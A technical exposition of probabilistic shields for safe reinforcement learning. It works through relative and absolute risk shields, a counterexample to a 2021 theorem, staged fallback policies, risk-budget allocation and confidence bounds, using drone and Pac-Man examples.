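The shield of Jansen and colleagues instead scores every action. It protects an agent that moves among others it can't control, such as Pac-Man among ghosts or a forklift truck among other trucks in a warehouse. The rule is to avoid collisions.

The construction begins with a model of the other agents. Jansen and colleagues watch each of them in small mazes and count how often it takes each turning, depending on roughly where the protected agent is. Using these frequencies as probabilities, together with a map, they build an MDP whose states record each agent's position and whose turn it is. The MDP leaves out the rewards, because whether Pac-Man has eaten a dot doesn't affect his chance of meeting a ghost, and tracking each dot would double the number of states. For one classic maze, the reduced model has about 10¹² states and the full model about 10⁵⁰.

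A model checker is a program that calculates the probability that a model satisfies a temporal logic formula. Here it calculates each action's risk, which is the probability of a collision within the next ten steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action. Jansen and colleagues limit the horizon because a collision is often certain over unlimited time, and because errors in the learned model build up as the horizon grows.

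The shield then compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. (This δ has nothing to do with the largest setback in slip counting.) At δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, the limit is 0.04. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the limit is 0.6. If some action has no risk at all, the shield blocks every action that has any. It is therefore strict where the agent is safe and lenient where the agent is already in danger. The safest action always remains, so the agent never gets stuck. The designer can also change δ during training, for instance by lowering it when the learner stops making progress.

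To save computing time, Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if the collisions were independent. For example, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 combine to 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. The result can be too low because each calculation assumes the best escape from one ghost, and Pac-Man can't run away from both when he is in a corridor with a ghost at each end.

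Brorholt and colleagues use an absolute threshold. Their shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with a probability of at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows actions whose probability is within κ of the safest action's. For example, with θ = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, if the safest action has a 0.85 probability, no action reaches 0.9, so the shield allows every action with a probability of at least 0.83.

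Both shields average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, while the 2021 algorithm uses only the worst one. At position 3 on the line, with five steps left, "forward" gives the drone a 0.926 chance of reaching 0 in time, and "back" gives it 0.656. A shield that required 0.7 would block only "back", but the 2021 algorithm deletes both. Averaging leaves the learner more actions to choose from, but it requires transition probabilities or at least intervals for them.

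### Small risks add up

Suppose p = 0.9 and a drone has to cross a windy gap. The crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failed crossing permanently breaks the rule. On the far side, the drone can either finish its task, which is certain to succeed, or take a detour that earns a high reward but requires a second crossing.

At the start, the drone has to cross the gap, and its chance of success is 0.9 if it finishes immediately afterwards. That meets the requirement. On the far side, the program checks the detour. The drone would still succeed with probability 0.9, so the detour is allowed too. A drone that always takes it completes the task with probability

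0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If a similar detour is available after every crossing, a drone that makes n crossings succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ. With seven crossings, the probability is 0.478.

Each check correctly gives the chance of success from the drone's current state. Once the drone has crossed the gap, that chance no longer includes the danger of the first crossing, because the drone has survived it. But episodes in which the first crossing failed still count as failures when the overall chance of success is compared with p.

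The relative shield would block this detour because finishing carries no risk, but it would allow the detour if finishing carried a small risk. For example, if finishing fails with probability 0.02, the detour has a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118. At δ = 0.1, the shield allows the detour because 0.1 × 0.118 = 0.0118, which is less than 0.02.

A short horizon lets risk build up even without detours. Suppose a shield accepts a 5 percent chance of a violation within the next ten steps, and every available action carries exactly that risk. An episode of 300 steps contains 30 such periods, so the agent completes it without a violation with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21.

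Researchers who work on shields know about this problem. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may break the rule with high probability, because the risk score assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current move, which a learner looking for reward often won't do. In 2026, Brorholt and colleagues wrote that their shield has no memory, which keeps the calculation manageable but means the shield doesn't account for the risk the agent took before reaching its current state.

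Jansen and colleagues also discuss a stricter score, calculated as if the agent will make the worst choices after the current move. An absolute limit on this score does bound the total risk, but it can leave the agent with no action. In the gap example with one possible detour, the worst case after setting out is two crossings, with a total risk of 0.19. If the limit is 0.1, the shield blocks the first crossing, which is the drone's only way to complete the task. The designer would want to allow the first crossing and block only the detour.

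### A counterexample to the 2021 theorem

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper gives a stronger guarantee than these shields do. According to the theorem, if the slip-counting formula gives at least p from every starting state, every episode satisfies the rule with probability at least p, whichever surviving actions the learner takes. The windy gap is not a counterexample, because the theorem assumes that the drone can recover from every slip, and it can't recover from a failed crossing.

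The line from 8 to 0 meets all the theorem's conditions. Every action has an outcome with a probability of at least 0.9, a slip sets the drone back by at most one position, and the drone can reach 0 from every position. The formula gives at least 0.736 from every starting position, so the theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 0.7. The following calculation, which is not from the published papers but can be checked with a pocket calculator, shows that the real probability can be lower.

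The drone flies from 8 to 2 without a slip with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.531. It then has four steps left and is two positions from its target, so it can afford one slip. Under the fallback policy, it succeeds from there with probability

0.9² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.810 + 0.146 = 0.956.

The remaining episodes contain at least one slip in the first six steps. If the first slip happens at one of the positions from 7 to 3, the drone has exactly enough steps left to reach 0 without another slip. Each of these five possibilities contributes 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0387 to the success probability, or 0.194 in total. A slip at position 8 costs the drone only one step, so it can afford one more failed move there. This case contributes 0.1 × (0.9⁸ + 0.1 × 0.9⁸) = 0.047. Together, the episodes with an early slip contribute 0.241. Under the fallback policy alone, the drone therefore succeeds with probability

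0.531 × 0.956 + 0.241 = 0.749.

Now suppose that entering position 3 is the only thing that earns a reward. At position 2 with four steps left, "back" is a permitted action, and it earns that reward a second time. The drone that takes it is at position 3 with three steps left and has to fly forward three times without a slip. Its chance of doing so is 0.9³ = 0.729. This is above 0.7, which is why the algorithm permits the detour. But for the whole episode, the probability of success is

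0.531 × 0.729 + 0.241 = 0.628.

| Course of the episode | Probability | Success, fallback policy only | Success, with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slip in the first six steps | 0.531 | 0.956 | 0.729 |
| At least one slip in the first six steps | 0.469 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| All episodes | 1 | 0.749 | 0.628 |

The guarantee can fail in the first episode, before the drone has learned about the reward. If the drone chooses between the two actions with equal probability whenever both are available, at position 2 and again at position 1, it succeeds with probability 0.668.

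A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a shield requires a 0.7 chance of success over the rest of the episode and allows only the safest action when none reaches 0.7. This shield also permits "back" at position 2, and the drone again succeeds with probability 0.628.

### Where the proof fails

The proof sorts the possible episodes by the time of the last free action, meaning the last action that the learner chose for itself. There are three groups:

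- In some episodes, the last action before the deadline is free. The algorithm permits a free action at that point only if it is certain to complete the task, so these episodes always succeed.
- In others, the last free action comes earlier and the fallback policy makes all the later moves. The algorithm permitted that free action because the bound was at least p in every state it could lead to. The proof concludes that these episodes succeed with probability at least p.
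- In the rest, the fallback policy makes every move. The bound is at least p at the start, and the proof again concludes that the episodes succeed with probability at least p.

The theorem would follow if all three conclusions were correct, but the proof uses the bound incorrectly. The bound is an average over all flights, lucky and unlucky, in which the fallback policy starts from a given state and keeps control. But an episode belongs to the group without free actions only if the drone never gets a free choice, and whether it gets one depends on its luck after the start.

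On the line, the drone gets a free choice if it makes its first six moves without a slip. The episodes without free actions are therefore exactly those in which it slipped early, and they succeed with probability 0.514. The proof assigns them at least 0.7 because it mistakenly applies the fallback policy's average over all episodes to this group. That average is as high as 0.749 because it includes the episodes without an early slip, in which the fallback policy would succeed with probability 0.956. The learner takes control in those episodes and reduces their success probability to 0.729.

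The same error can affect episodes with an early free action. Identifying a free action as the last one requires knowing that the drone didn't regain its freedom later. A slip is more likely given that information, so the bound from before the slip no longer applies.

Checking every step does give a weaker guarantee. Whenever the fallback policy takes over, the drone is in a state with a bound of at least p, so with at least that probability it will either complete the task or regain its free choice. If the fallback policy can take over at most m times in an episode, the success probability is therefore at least pᵐ. On the line, m is 2 and the guarantee is 0.49, well below the actual 0.628. The windy gap shows that the loss can be as large as this kind of bound allows, because n crossings there succeed with probability exactly 0.9ⁿ.

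The two follow-up papers by members of the same group neither mention the problem nor cite a correction. In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues say the 2021 method differs from theirs mainly in its flexible deadlines and narrower scope. In the policy-switching paper, Lin and colleagues repeat that the 2021 method guarantees the required probability throughout learning, but criticise it for learning over a large state space and accepting only a narrow class of formulas.

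In the 2021 simulations, success rates were above p in every reported setting, and in the comparison by Lin and colleagues the algorithm was more cautious than necessary. The slip-counting formula tends to underestimate the drone's chances on a grid, and the resulting margin can hide the loss from repeated free choices. So the counterexample shows that the theorem can't guarantee the target for every MDP that meets its conditions, not that the delivery drone fell short of its target.

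### Letting the fallback policy finish

A simple fix is to keep the fallback policy in control, once it takes over, until the drone has satisfied or broken the rule. On the line, the fallback policy takes over at the first step and flies the drone all the way to 0, so the drone can't take the detour at position 2. Its chance of success is 0.749 in every episode.

A correct proof groups the episodes by the time at which the fallback policy first takes over, which depends only on what has already happened. Suppose the fallback policy takes over after some free actions. The last of them was permitted only because every possible next state had a bound of at least p, so the drone is now in such a state. The bound applies because the fallback policy keeps control from here on, so the drone succeeds with probability at least p, whatever happened before. If the fallback policy takes over at the start,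 the condition on the starting states guarantees the same probability. If it never takes over, the learner's final action is certain to satisfy the rule. The chance of success is at least p in each case, and so is the average over all cases.

The 2023 algorithm includes this repair. Lin and colleagues calculate the bounds with the backward recursion and, as in 2021, delete every action that could lead to a state with a bound below p. During learning, once the program finds a state with no remaining actions, the fallback policy chooses every move until the drone reaches an accepting state or the trash state. The proof has separate cases for episodes with only free actions, episodes in which the fallback policy takes over partway, and episodes in which it has control from the start. This proof avoids the gap in the 2021 proof because the fallback policy can't lose control after a run of good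 luck.

Lin and colleagues say the flag's drawback is that the learned policy may be too conservative, and they don't present the flag as a correction. Suppose the drone has to hurry at the start of its route but would have plenty of time later. The fallback policy takes over early, and the learner can't use the extra time until the whole task is complete. In one of their examples, with p = 0.9 and an assumed slip bound of 0.08, the fallback policy takes over at step 4 of a 35-step episode and keeps control until the robot has made all its deliveries. The robot never learns to visit the cell with the highest reward.

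### Returning control in stages

The second algorithm in the 2023 paper gives control back to the learner at fixed times. The designer divides the episode into stages and chooses a required probability for each one, so that

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N = p.

The algorithm starts with the last stage. It computes that stage's bounds with the ordinary recursion and deletes actions at the threshold p_N instead of p. In the stage before that, the drone succeeds if it ends in a state from which it can complete the last stage with a guaranteed probability of at least p_N, even if the whole task is not yet complete. The algorithm assigns the value 1 to these states and 0 to all others, then works backwards through the stage as before. It repeats this for every earlier stage.

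During learning, the fallback policy keeps control until the end of the current stage unless the drone completes the whole task earlier. At the start of the next stage, the learner can choose again if any action is still allowed. The guarantee requires a bound of at least p₁ for the first stage from every starting state, and each later stage must have at least one state from which the drone can meet that stage's threshold.

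The thresholds multiply across stages. Suppose the drone completes the first of two stages with probability at least p₁ and, from every state that counts as a success in the first, completes the second with probability at least p₂. Then the whole episode succeeds with probability at least p₁p₂. The proof applies the single-stage theorem to each stage in turn. That theorem is sound because the fallback policy, once in control, stays in control until the stage ends.

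In the windy gap example, suppose p = 0.9 and there is one stage for each side of the gap. The first crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, so p₁ can't be higher than 0.9. The second threshold then has to be 1, and the algorithm deletes the detour because its success isn't certain. If the designer needs only p = 0.8, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.889 are enough. The detour then passes the second check, and the drone succeeds with probability 0.81.

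In their experiment, Lin and colleagues split a 35-step delivery task into four stages that end at the deadlines of its four legs, after steps 8, 15, 22 and 35. They give each stage the same threshold, the fourth root of p.

| Required probability for the episode | Threshold for each of four stages |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.841 |
| 0.7 | 0.915 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 |

Every stage has to be more reliable than the episode as a whole, so equal thresholds can fail where unequal ones work. Suppose p = 0.9 and the drone can complete the first of four legs with a guaranteed probability of only 0.93. Equal thresholds would be 0.974 each, which the first leg can't meet. But if the other three legs are easy, the designer can set the thresholds to 0.93, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.988, which multiply to just over 0.9. Lin and colleagues leave the best way to divide the time and the probability to future research.

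The designer fixes these thresholds before training, and they are the same in every episode. In some episodes, the drone takes no risk in the first stage because it finds nothing there worth a detour. The second stage's threshold still doesn't change, so the drone can't take extra risk for a better detour later.

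## How can the learner count the risk it has already taken?

With a running count of risk, the learner can respond to what happens during an episode, which it can't do with thresholds fixed before training. The probability p applies to the average over everything that could have happened. The obvious method is to add up the extra risk of each move and stop the drone from exploring once the total reaches 1 − p, but that total covers only the events of one episode.

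Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show the problem with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In drone terms, the wind carries the drone either left or right, each with probability 0.5. In both places, the drone can choose a safe action or a reckless one that is certain to break the rule. The required probability of keeping the rule is p = 0.5. On the left, the reckless action adds 0.5 to the count, because the drone gets there in only half of all episodes. This is within the limit, so the drone may take the action. On the right, the count also starts from zero, so the drone may take the reckless action there too. A drone that is reckless in both places breaks the rule in every episode.

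A drone that is reckless in only one of the two places would comply. But when the drone is on the left, a shield that uses only data from the current episode can't determine what the drone would have done on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any violation limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no such shield that both enforces the limit and leaves every compliant policy unchanged.

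In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the learner holds a risk budget, which is the probability of violation still allowed for the rest of the episode. Before it knows the outcome of its next move, it divides this budget among the states that the move could lead to. In the example, the drone starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it before the wind blows. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would then be 1, which is more than the budget allows.

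### The smallest budget a state needs

Some risk is unavoidable, so each state needs a minimum budget. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from state s. If s already breaks the rule, β(s) = 1. Otherwise,

β(s) = min Σ Δ(s, a, s′) β(s′),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′ and the minimum is over the actions a. The calculation requires a full safety model. If the rule has a deadline, one backward pass through the time-product MDP gives the exact values. They equal 1 − f, where f is the guaranteed chance of success from the earlier recursion with intervals of zero width.

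When the rule has no deadline, a computer has to calculate β by repeated updates, and the starting value affects the result if the updates stop early. Suppose the safest action in a gusty cell breaks the rule with probability 0.1, takes the drone out of danger with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it in the cell. The true value of β is 0.5. Updates that start from 0 give 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, while updates that start from 1 give 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756. A designer who stopped after three updates from 0 would treat a risk budget of 0.244 as enough, although the drone needs 0.5.

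The paper therefore uses interval iteration, which runs both sequences until they nearly meet, and keeps the upper values. States in which the agent can circle forever need separate treatment, because the upper sequence can get stuck there. Another update must also never raise the upper values. Every state then has at least one action whose next states need, on average, no more budget than the state itself, so a learner that holds the minimum budget always has a permitted move.

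### Dividing the budget

The construction adds the remaining budget q to the state, so the learner acts on pairs (s, q). At the start of each episode, q = 1 − p. With each action a, the learner chooses an allocation α(s′) for every possible next state. The allocation has to meet two conditions:

- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every possible next state s′.
- Σ Δ(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q.

If the drone arrives in s′, its new budget is α(s′).

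In the windy gap example, each crossing fails with probability 0.1 and p is 0.9, so the drone starts with a budget of 0.1. A failed crossing breaks the rule, so the drone has to assign 1 to that outcome. If it assigns x to the far side, the second condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9x ≤ 0.1,

and x has to be 0. On the far side, the drone can finish its task, which carries no risk. The detour, which passed the stepwise check, would need a budget of 0.1, so the shield refuses it.

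If the designer accepts a total risk of 0.19, the same calculation leaves the drone with a risk budget of 0.1 on the far side. It can then take one detour, which reduces the budget to 0. Its overall chance of success is 0.81, exactly the required probability.

The budget can also grow during an episode. Suppose a drone with a budget of 0.05 flies to a lookout point and, in half of all episodes, finds something worth a detour with a risk of 0.1. The drone can assign a budget of 0.1 to those episodes and 0 to the others, since the average is 0.05. Fixed stages don't allow this, because both cases have the same threshold.

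Earlier work contains parts of this idea. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) adds the remaining risk allowance to the state in planning problems. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) lets the policy choose its next budget along with its action, and its exploration policy keeps the average next budget within the current one. But the chosen budget is the same wherever the action leads, so the drone at the lookout point couldn't save its budget for the episodes in which it finds something.

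### Why the bound holds for every policy

Suppose the learner is in state s with budget q. Let vₙ be its probability of breaking the rule within the next n steps, given everything that has happened so far. The proof that vₙ ≤ q is by induction on n.

For n = 0, either the rule is already broken, in which case β(s) = 1 and q must be 1, or v₀ = 0. In both cases v₀ ≤ q. Now suppose the claim holds for n steps from every state, budget and history. For n + 1 steps, the learner first moves to some s′ with budget α(s′), and from there its risk over n steps is at most α(s′). So

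vₙ₊₁ ≤ Σ Δ(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q.

If the learner picks its action and allocation at random, the inequality holds for each possible choice and therefore for their average. The bound holds for any n, so it covers the whole run. At the start q is 1 − p, so the learner satisfies the rule with probability at least p.

The proof does not depend on how good the policy is. The same bound holds for an untrained neural network, a trained one, and random exploration, provided that each allocation meets the two conditions. The paper states its theorem for memoryless policies, whose choices depend only on the current state and budget. The induction above also covers policies that depend on the past, including one that the learning algorithm updates in the middle of an episode. The guarantee therefore holds in every training episode, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

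### Why the best policy may need a random choice

Suppose a drone has a risk budget of 0.1 and a choice of two routes. On the calm route, it runs no risk and earns a reward of 1. On the windy route, it breaks the rule with probability 0.2 and earns an average reward of 11. If it always takes the same route, it has to take the calm one. If it chooses between them with equal probability, its risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and its expected reward is 6.

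No deterministic policy achieves this. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) makes the same point about planning under a risk limit in general, where randomised policies are strictly more powerful than deterministic ones. A little randomness is often enough. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), Feinberg and Shwartz proved in 1996 that if there is one constraint, the starting state is fixed, and reward and cost have the same discount factor, then some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

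The budget allows such mixtures because the proof needs only the average allocation to stay within q, and this average can include the learner's own random choice. If the learner takes action a with probability xₐ, the second condition becomes

Σ xₐ Σ Δ(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q,

where the outer sum is over the actions. The windy route alone would use 0.2 and doesn't fit. A mixture fits if it includes the windy route with probability 0.5 or less.

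For any allocation, the learner only needs to consider single actions that fit the budget and mixtures of one action that fits and one that doesn't, in proportions that use up the budget exactly. Every other permitted mixture is an average of these. The learner selects one of these options and the program makes the random draw, so a deterministic policy in the enlarged problem can produce random behaviour in the original one.

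The line from 8 to 0, where the 2021 theorem failed, shows how this works over a whole episode. At p = 0.7, the drone's chance of failure can be at most 0.3. The lowest it can achieve is 1 − 0.749 = 0.251, so it can take 0.049 of extra risk. It reaches position 2 without a slip with probability 0.531. If it saves all the extra risk for that case, it can raise its chance of failure there by 0.049 / 0.531 = 0.092. The move "back" lowers its chance of success there from 0.956 to 0.729, a drop of 0.227, so the drone can go back with a probability of about 0.092 / 0.227 = 0.41. Its chance of success over the whole episode is then 0.7, compared with 0.628 if it always goes back.

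When the drone chooses between the two routes at random, the promised risk of 0.1 applies before the draw. If the draw selects the windy route, the risk of that flight is 0.2. A designer who wants a risk of at most 0.1 on every route the drone takes has to forbid the random choice and accept a reward of 1.

### When the budget costs no reward

In a finite MDP with exact values of β, the budget does not rule out any behaviour that meets the risk limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best policy in the enlarged problem earns as much as the best compliant policy in the original problem, even if the compliant policy uses randomness and memory.

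For any compliant policy, the proof assigns to each next state the probability that the policy breaks the rule from there. These allocations are never below β, because β is the lowest probability any policy can achieve. Their average equals the policy's current risk, so they fit the budget. Every compliant policy is therefore still available. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because here the learner announces in advance how much risk it will take on each branch.

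The original problem can require memory because rewards are discounted, while a violation counts fully whenever it happens. The best action in a state may then depend on how the agent got there. In the enlarged problem, the budget provides the necessary information about that history, and some optimal policy is memoryless and deterministic.

In practice, the computed values of β are slightly too high. The theorem then guarantees that the best achievable reward approaches the true optimum as the error shrinks to zero, but only if some policy breaks the rule with probability strictly below 1 − p (Slater's condition). If the safest policy has a risk of exactly 0.1 and the budget is also 0.1, a computed minimum of 0.1001 would stop the drone from starting.

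### Experiments on grids, a data buffer and Pac-Man

The theorem shows that a good policy exists, but it does not show that a learning algorithm will find it. The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a neural network policy in small steps.

| Environment | States | Maximum steps per episode | Violation limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
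| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, both versions | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the colour bomb grids, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching certain coloured zones and must avoid bombs. In bridge crossing, it must reach the far side without falling into lava. Each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.1 in colour bomb and 0.04 in bridge crossing. In Pac-Man, the agent collects coins and avoids one ghost. In media streaming, it keeps a data buffer from running empty, but may choose the fast filling rate at most 20 times in 40 steps.

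The comparison included PPO without a shield and two methods that learn to respect a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the size of that penalty during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits each policy update based on an estimate of how the update will affect the constraint.

The shielded agent stayed within the violation limit throughout training in every environment. Its reward rose to almost 1, the maximum, in both colour bomb grids and both bridge crossings. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in bridge crossing, where the unshielded agent could go straight through the danger while the shielded agent had to find the bridge or a way around the lava. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraints but earned less reward than the shielded agent.

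The paper tested whether the low limits had held these two methods back by raising the limit to 0.5 and running each method three times instead of ten. In the first colour bomb grid and in media streaming, CPO now reached the best policy while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. Neither method converged within a million steps in the second colour bomb grid or the two bridge crossings.

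The shield has one advantage in this comparison, because its designer supplies the safety dynamics, while the other two methods have to learn about danger from experience. The experiments are also too short to confirm the strictest limit, so the evidence for that limit is the proof. Media streaming had about 625 training episodes per run, so even an agent with a violation probability of exactly 0.001 would break the rule less than once per run on average.

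### What the construction requires

As with the slip bound, the guarantee can fail if the designer's probabilities are wrong. The paper suggests improving a cautious estimate of the dynamics during training, but doesn't test this. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the known dynamics with a learned estimate of future cost, so its bound depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

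The learner must choose allocations as well as actions, so an existing learner that outputs only actions cannot be used. Heck and colleagues offer an alternative for such learners, although they also assume a known model. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it blocked and permits those that keep the worst combination of all permitted choices within the limit. The new permissions apply only from the next episode. If they applied immediately, a drone on the left could be allowed to act recklessly there, and a drone on the right could be allowed to do the same in another episode, which would recreate the original problem.

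They tested this online shield on a battery-powered device that has to serve as many requests as possible. With a violation limit of 0.05, an agent trained only for reward had a violation probability of 0.479. A stepwise shield that compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one did not change this probability. The online shield reduced it to 0.047 and still allowed 84 percent of the agent's choices. However, the online shield may need a large record of histories and choices before it allows much exploration.

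The budget method covers only rules about avoiding bad states, so the designer has to convert a temporal rule into that form first. In the media streaming task, which allows at most 20 fast actions, the buffer level doesn't record how many the agent has used. The state therefore also includes a counter, and a count of 21 is bad. The 21 buffer levels and 22 counter values give 462 states. For a rule with deadlines, the automaton replaces the counter. Every run of the delivery task ends in either an accepting state or the trash state, so completing the delivery with probability at least p is the same as avoiding the trash state with at least that probability.

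This conversion makes the learning problem larger. The time-product MDP of the delivery task already has thousands of states, and the budget adds a continuous number to each. A Q-table can't have a separate row for every possible budget. Rounding each allocation down, for example to a multiple of 0.01, would preserve the guarantee as long as no allocation fell below β, but it would leave some of the budget unused. The paper instead uses a neural network that takes the budget as an input. The network has to learn how to act for each combination of cell, progress, time and remaining risk. According to the paper, the larger state and action spaces may slow learning.

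## Can the learner ignore the rule in some episodes and keep the promise?

The learning problem is much smaller if the learner can ignore the rule. In their policy-switching paper, Lin and colleagues therefore choose at random, before each episode, between the fallback policy and a learner that only collects reward. The fallback policy, if chosen, flies the drone until the delivery is complete. If the learner is chosen instead, it makes every move, and nothing stops it from missing the delivery.

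The learner's Q-table needs one row for each of the 64 cells, compared with 9,548 for the time-product MDP. The learner also gets some practice in fallback episodes, because it takes over for the remaining steps once the drone has completed the delivery. On an 8 × 8 grid with diagonal moves, any two cells are at most seven moves apart unless obstacles are in the way, so a drone that seldom slips can finish all three legs in less than half of its 62 steps. A rule such as "always stay in the zone" leaves no steps for the learner in a fallback episode, because the drone can break the rule until the last step.

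### How often the fallback policy has to fly

Let r be the probability that the fallback policy satisfies the rule from the current starting state, and let c be the probability that the draw selects it. In a free episode, meaning one that the learner controls from the start, the rule holds with some unknown probability u. The overall chance of satisfying the rule is

c r + (1 − c) u ≥ c r.

The designer knows nothing about u, so the calculation treats it as zero. The chance of satisfying the rule is then at least p if c is at least p/r. With r = 0.95 and p = 0.7, the fallback policy has to run in 73.7 percent of episodes, and the learner can ignore the rule in the other 26.3 percent. If r is below p, no value of c is high enough to guarantee p. The method therefore requires r ≥ p from every starting state, which the designer can check before training with the lower bounds from slip counting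 or the recursion.

The program doesn't know r exactly, so it uses an estimate ℓ that should lie below it, and sets

c = min(1, p/ℓ).

Suppose ℓ is no higher than r. If ℓ ≤ p, the fallback policy runs in every episode and succeeds with probability r, which is at least p. If ℓ > p, the chance of success is at least (p/ℓ) × r, which is at least p because r/ℓ is at least 1. This is the whole proof of Theorem 3 in the paper, and it works for any learning algorithm because it does not depend on u.

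### Estimating the fallback policy's reliability

For each starting state, the program counts the fallback episodes n, the successes S and the failures F. The estimate ℓ is the lower end of the Wilson score interval, a formula from 1927 for estimating a success rate from repeated trials:

ℓ = (S + z²/2) / (n + z²) − z / (n + z²) × √(SF/n + z²/4).

The number z sets the confidence level, and z = 2.58 corresponds to 99 percent. After 95 successes in 100 trials,

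ℓ = 98.328 / 106.656 − (2.58 / 106.656) × √(4.75 + 1.664) = 0.922 − 0.061 = 0.861.

At p = 0.7, c is 0.7 / 0.861 = 0.813. The fallback policy flies about 81 percent of the episodes, and the other 19 percent have no protection. If r is actually 0.95, the guaranteed chance of success is 0.813 × 0.95 = 0.773, so the fallback policy flies more episodes than it needs to. More trials reduce this excess, as the table shows for a fallback policy that succeeds in 95 percent of its trials.

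| Fallback episodes so far | Lower bound ℓ | Free episodes at p = 0.7 | Free episodes at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.681 | none | none |
| 100 | 0.861 | 18.7% | none |
| 1,000 | 0.929 | 24.7% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.944 | 25.9% | 4.7% |
| No limit | 0.950 | 26.3% | 5.3% |

At first c is 1, and the program waits for a minimum number of trials before it uses the estimate. If every trial succeeds, the formula reduces to n/(n + z²), and the first free episode needs at least 16 trials at p = 0.7, 60 at p = 0.9 and 659 at p = 0.99. The program counts trials separately for each starting cell, which makes the wait longer. If 1,000 episodes were split evenly among the 64 starting cells, no cell would have enough trials for a free episode even at p = 0.7.

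Lin and colleagues define the counts over fallback episodes only, but their printed algorithm updates them after every episode, so a program that followed it would count the learner's failures against the fallback policy. With r = 0.95, p = 0.7 and a learner that never makes the delivery, ℓ would settle near 0.815 and only 14 percent of episodes would be free. The drone would comply more often than necessary and collect less reward.

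### One look or many

The proof needs ℓ ≤ r, and the Wilson formula provides this only approximately. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the unsound methods because its confidence level holds only on average over all possible success rates, and for some rates the interval misses the true rate more often than it should. The paper recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which reaches the stated confidence level for every rate. For 95 successes in 100 trials, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.865. The Wilson bound is slightly lower, and therefore more cautious, in this example.

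A more serious problem is that the program recalculates ℓ after each episode. A 99 percent confidence level applies to a single calculation, made after a number of trials chosen in advance. Suppose r and p are both 0.7, so that ℓ is too high whenever it permits a free episode. If the program calculates ℓ only once, after 52 trials, the probability that ℓ exceeds r is 0.47 percent, close to the 0.5 percent that a 99 percent interval should leave at each end. If the program calculates ℓ after every trial, the probability that ℓ exceeds r at least once in the first 52 is about 1.4 percent, three times as high. With unlimited trials, ℓ is certain to exceed r eventually.

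*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) simulates runs of 100,000 random draws. As the runs get longer, the share in which an ordinary 95 percent interval has missed the true value at least once rises past 5 percent. Exact intervals don't prevent this. Budde and colleagues warn that it is unsound to recalculate the Clopper–Pearson interval after every sample and stop once it is narrow enough.

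If the estimate ℓ is wrong, the real chance of success is still at least p × r/ℓ. For example, an estimate of 0.75 when r is 0.7 lowers the guarantee from 0.7 to 0.653. Since ℓ can't exceed 1, c never falls below p, and the chance of success never falls below p × r. At p = 0.9, the chance of success is at least 0.81 even with the worst possible estimate. The fallback policy also still runs in most episodes, which provide data for correcting the estimate.

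### Ways to repair the estimate

The simplest fix is to calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound only once, after a number of fallback episodes chosen in advance, say 100 from a given starting cell. If 95 of them succeed, the learner can ignore the rule in 19 percent of later episodes from that cell. Because the bound is never updated, this share doesn't rise with more data.

Howard and colleagues define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each observation, such that with probability 1 − α all of them contain the true value. The program can therefore check the interval after every observation and act on it at any time, including a time that depends on the data.

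For successes and failures, one such sequence takes a single line. After S successes in n trials, keep every candidate rate q for which

(n + 1) × C(n, S) q^S (1 − q)^(n−S) > 0.01.

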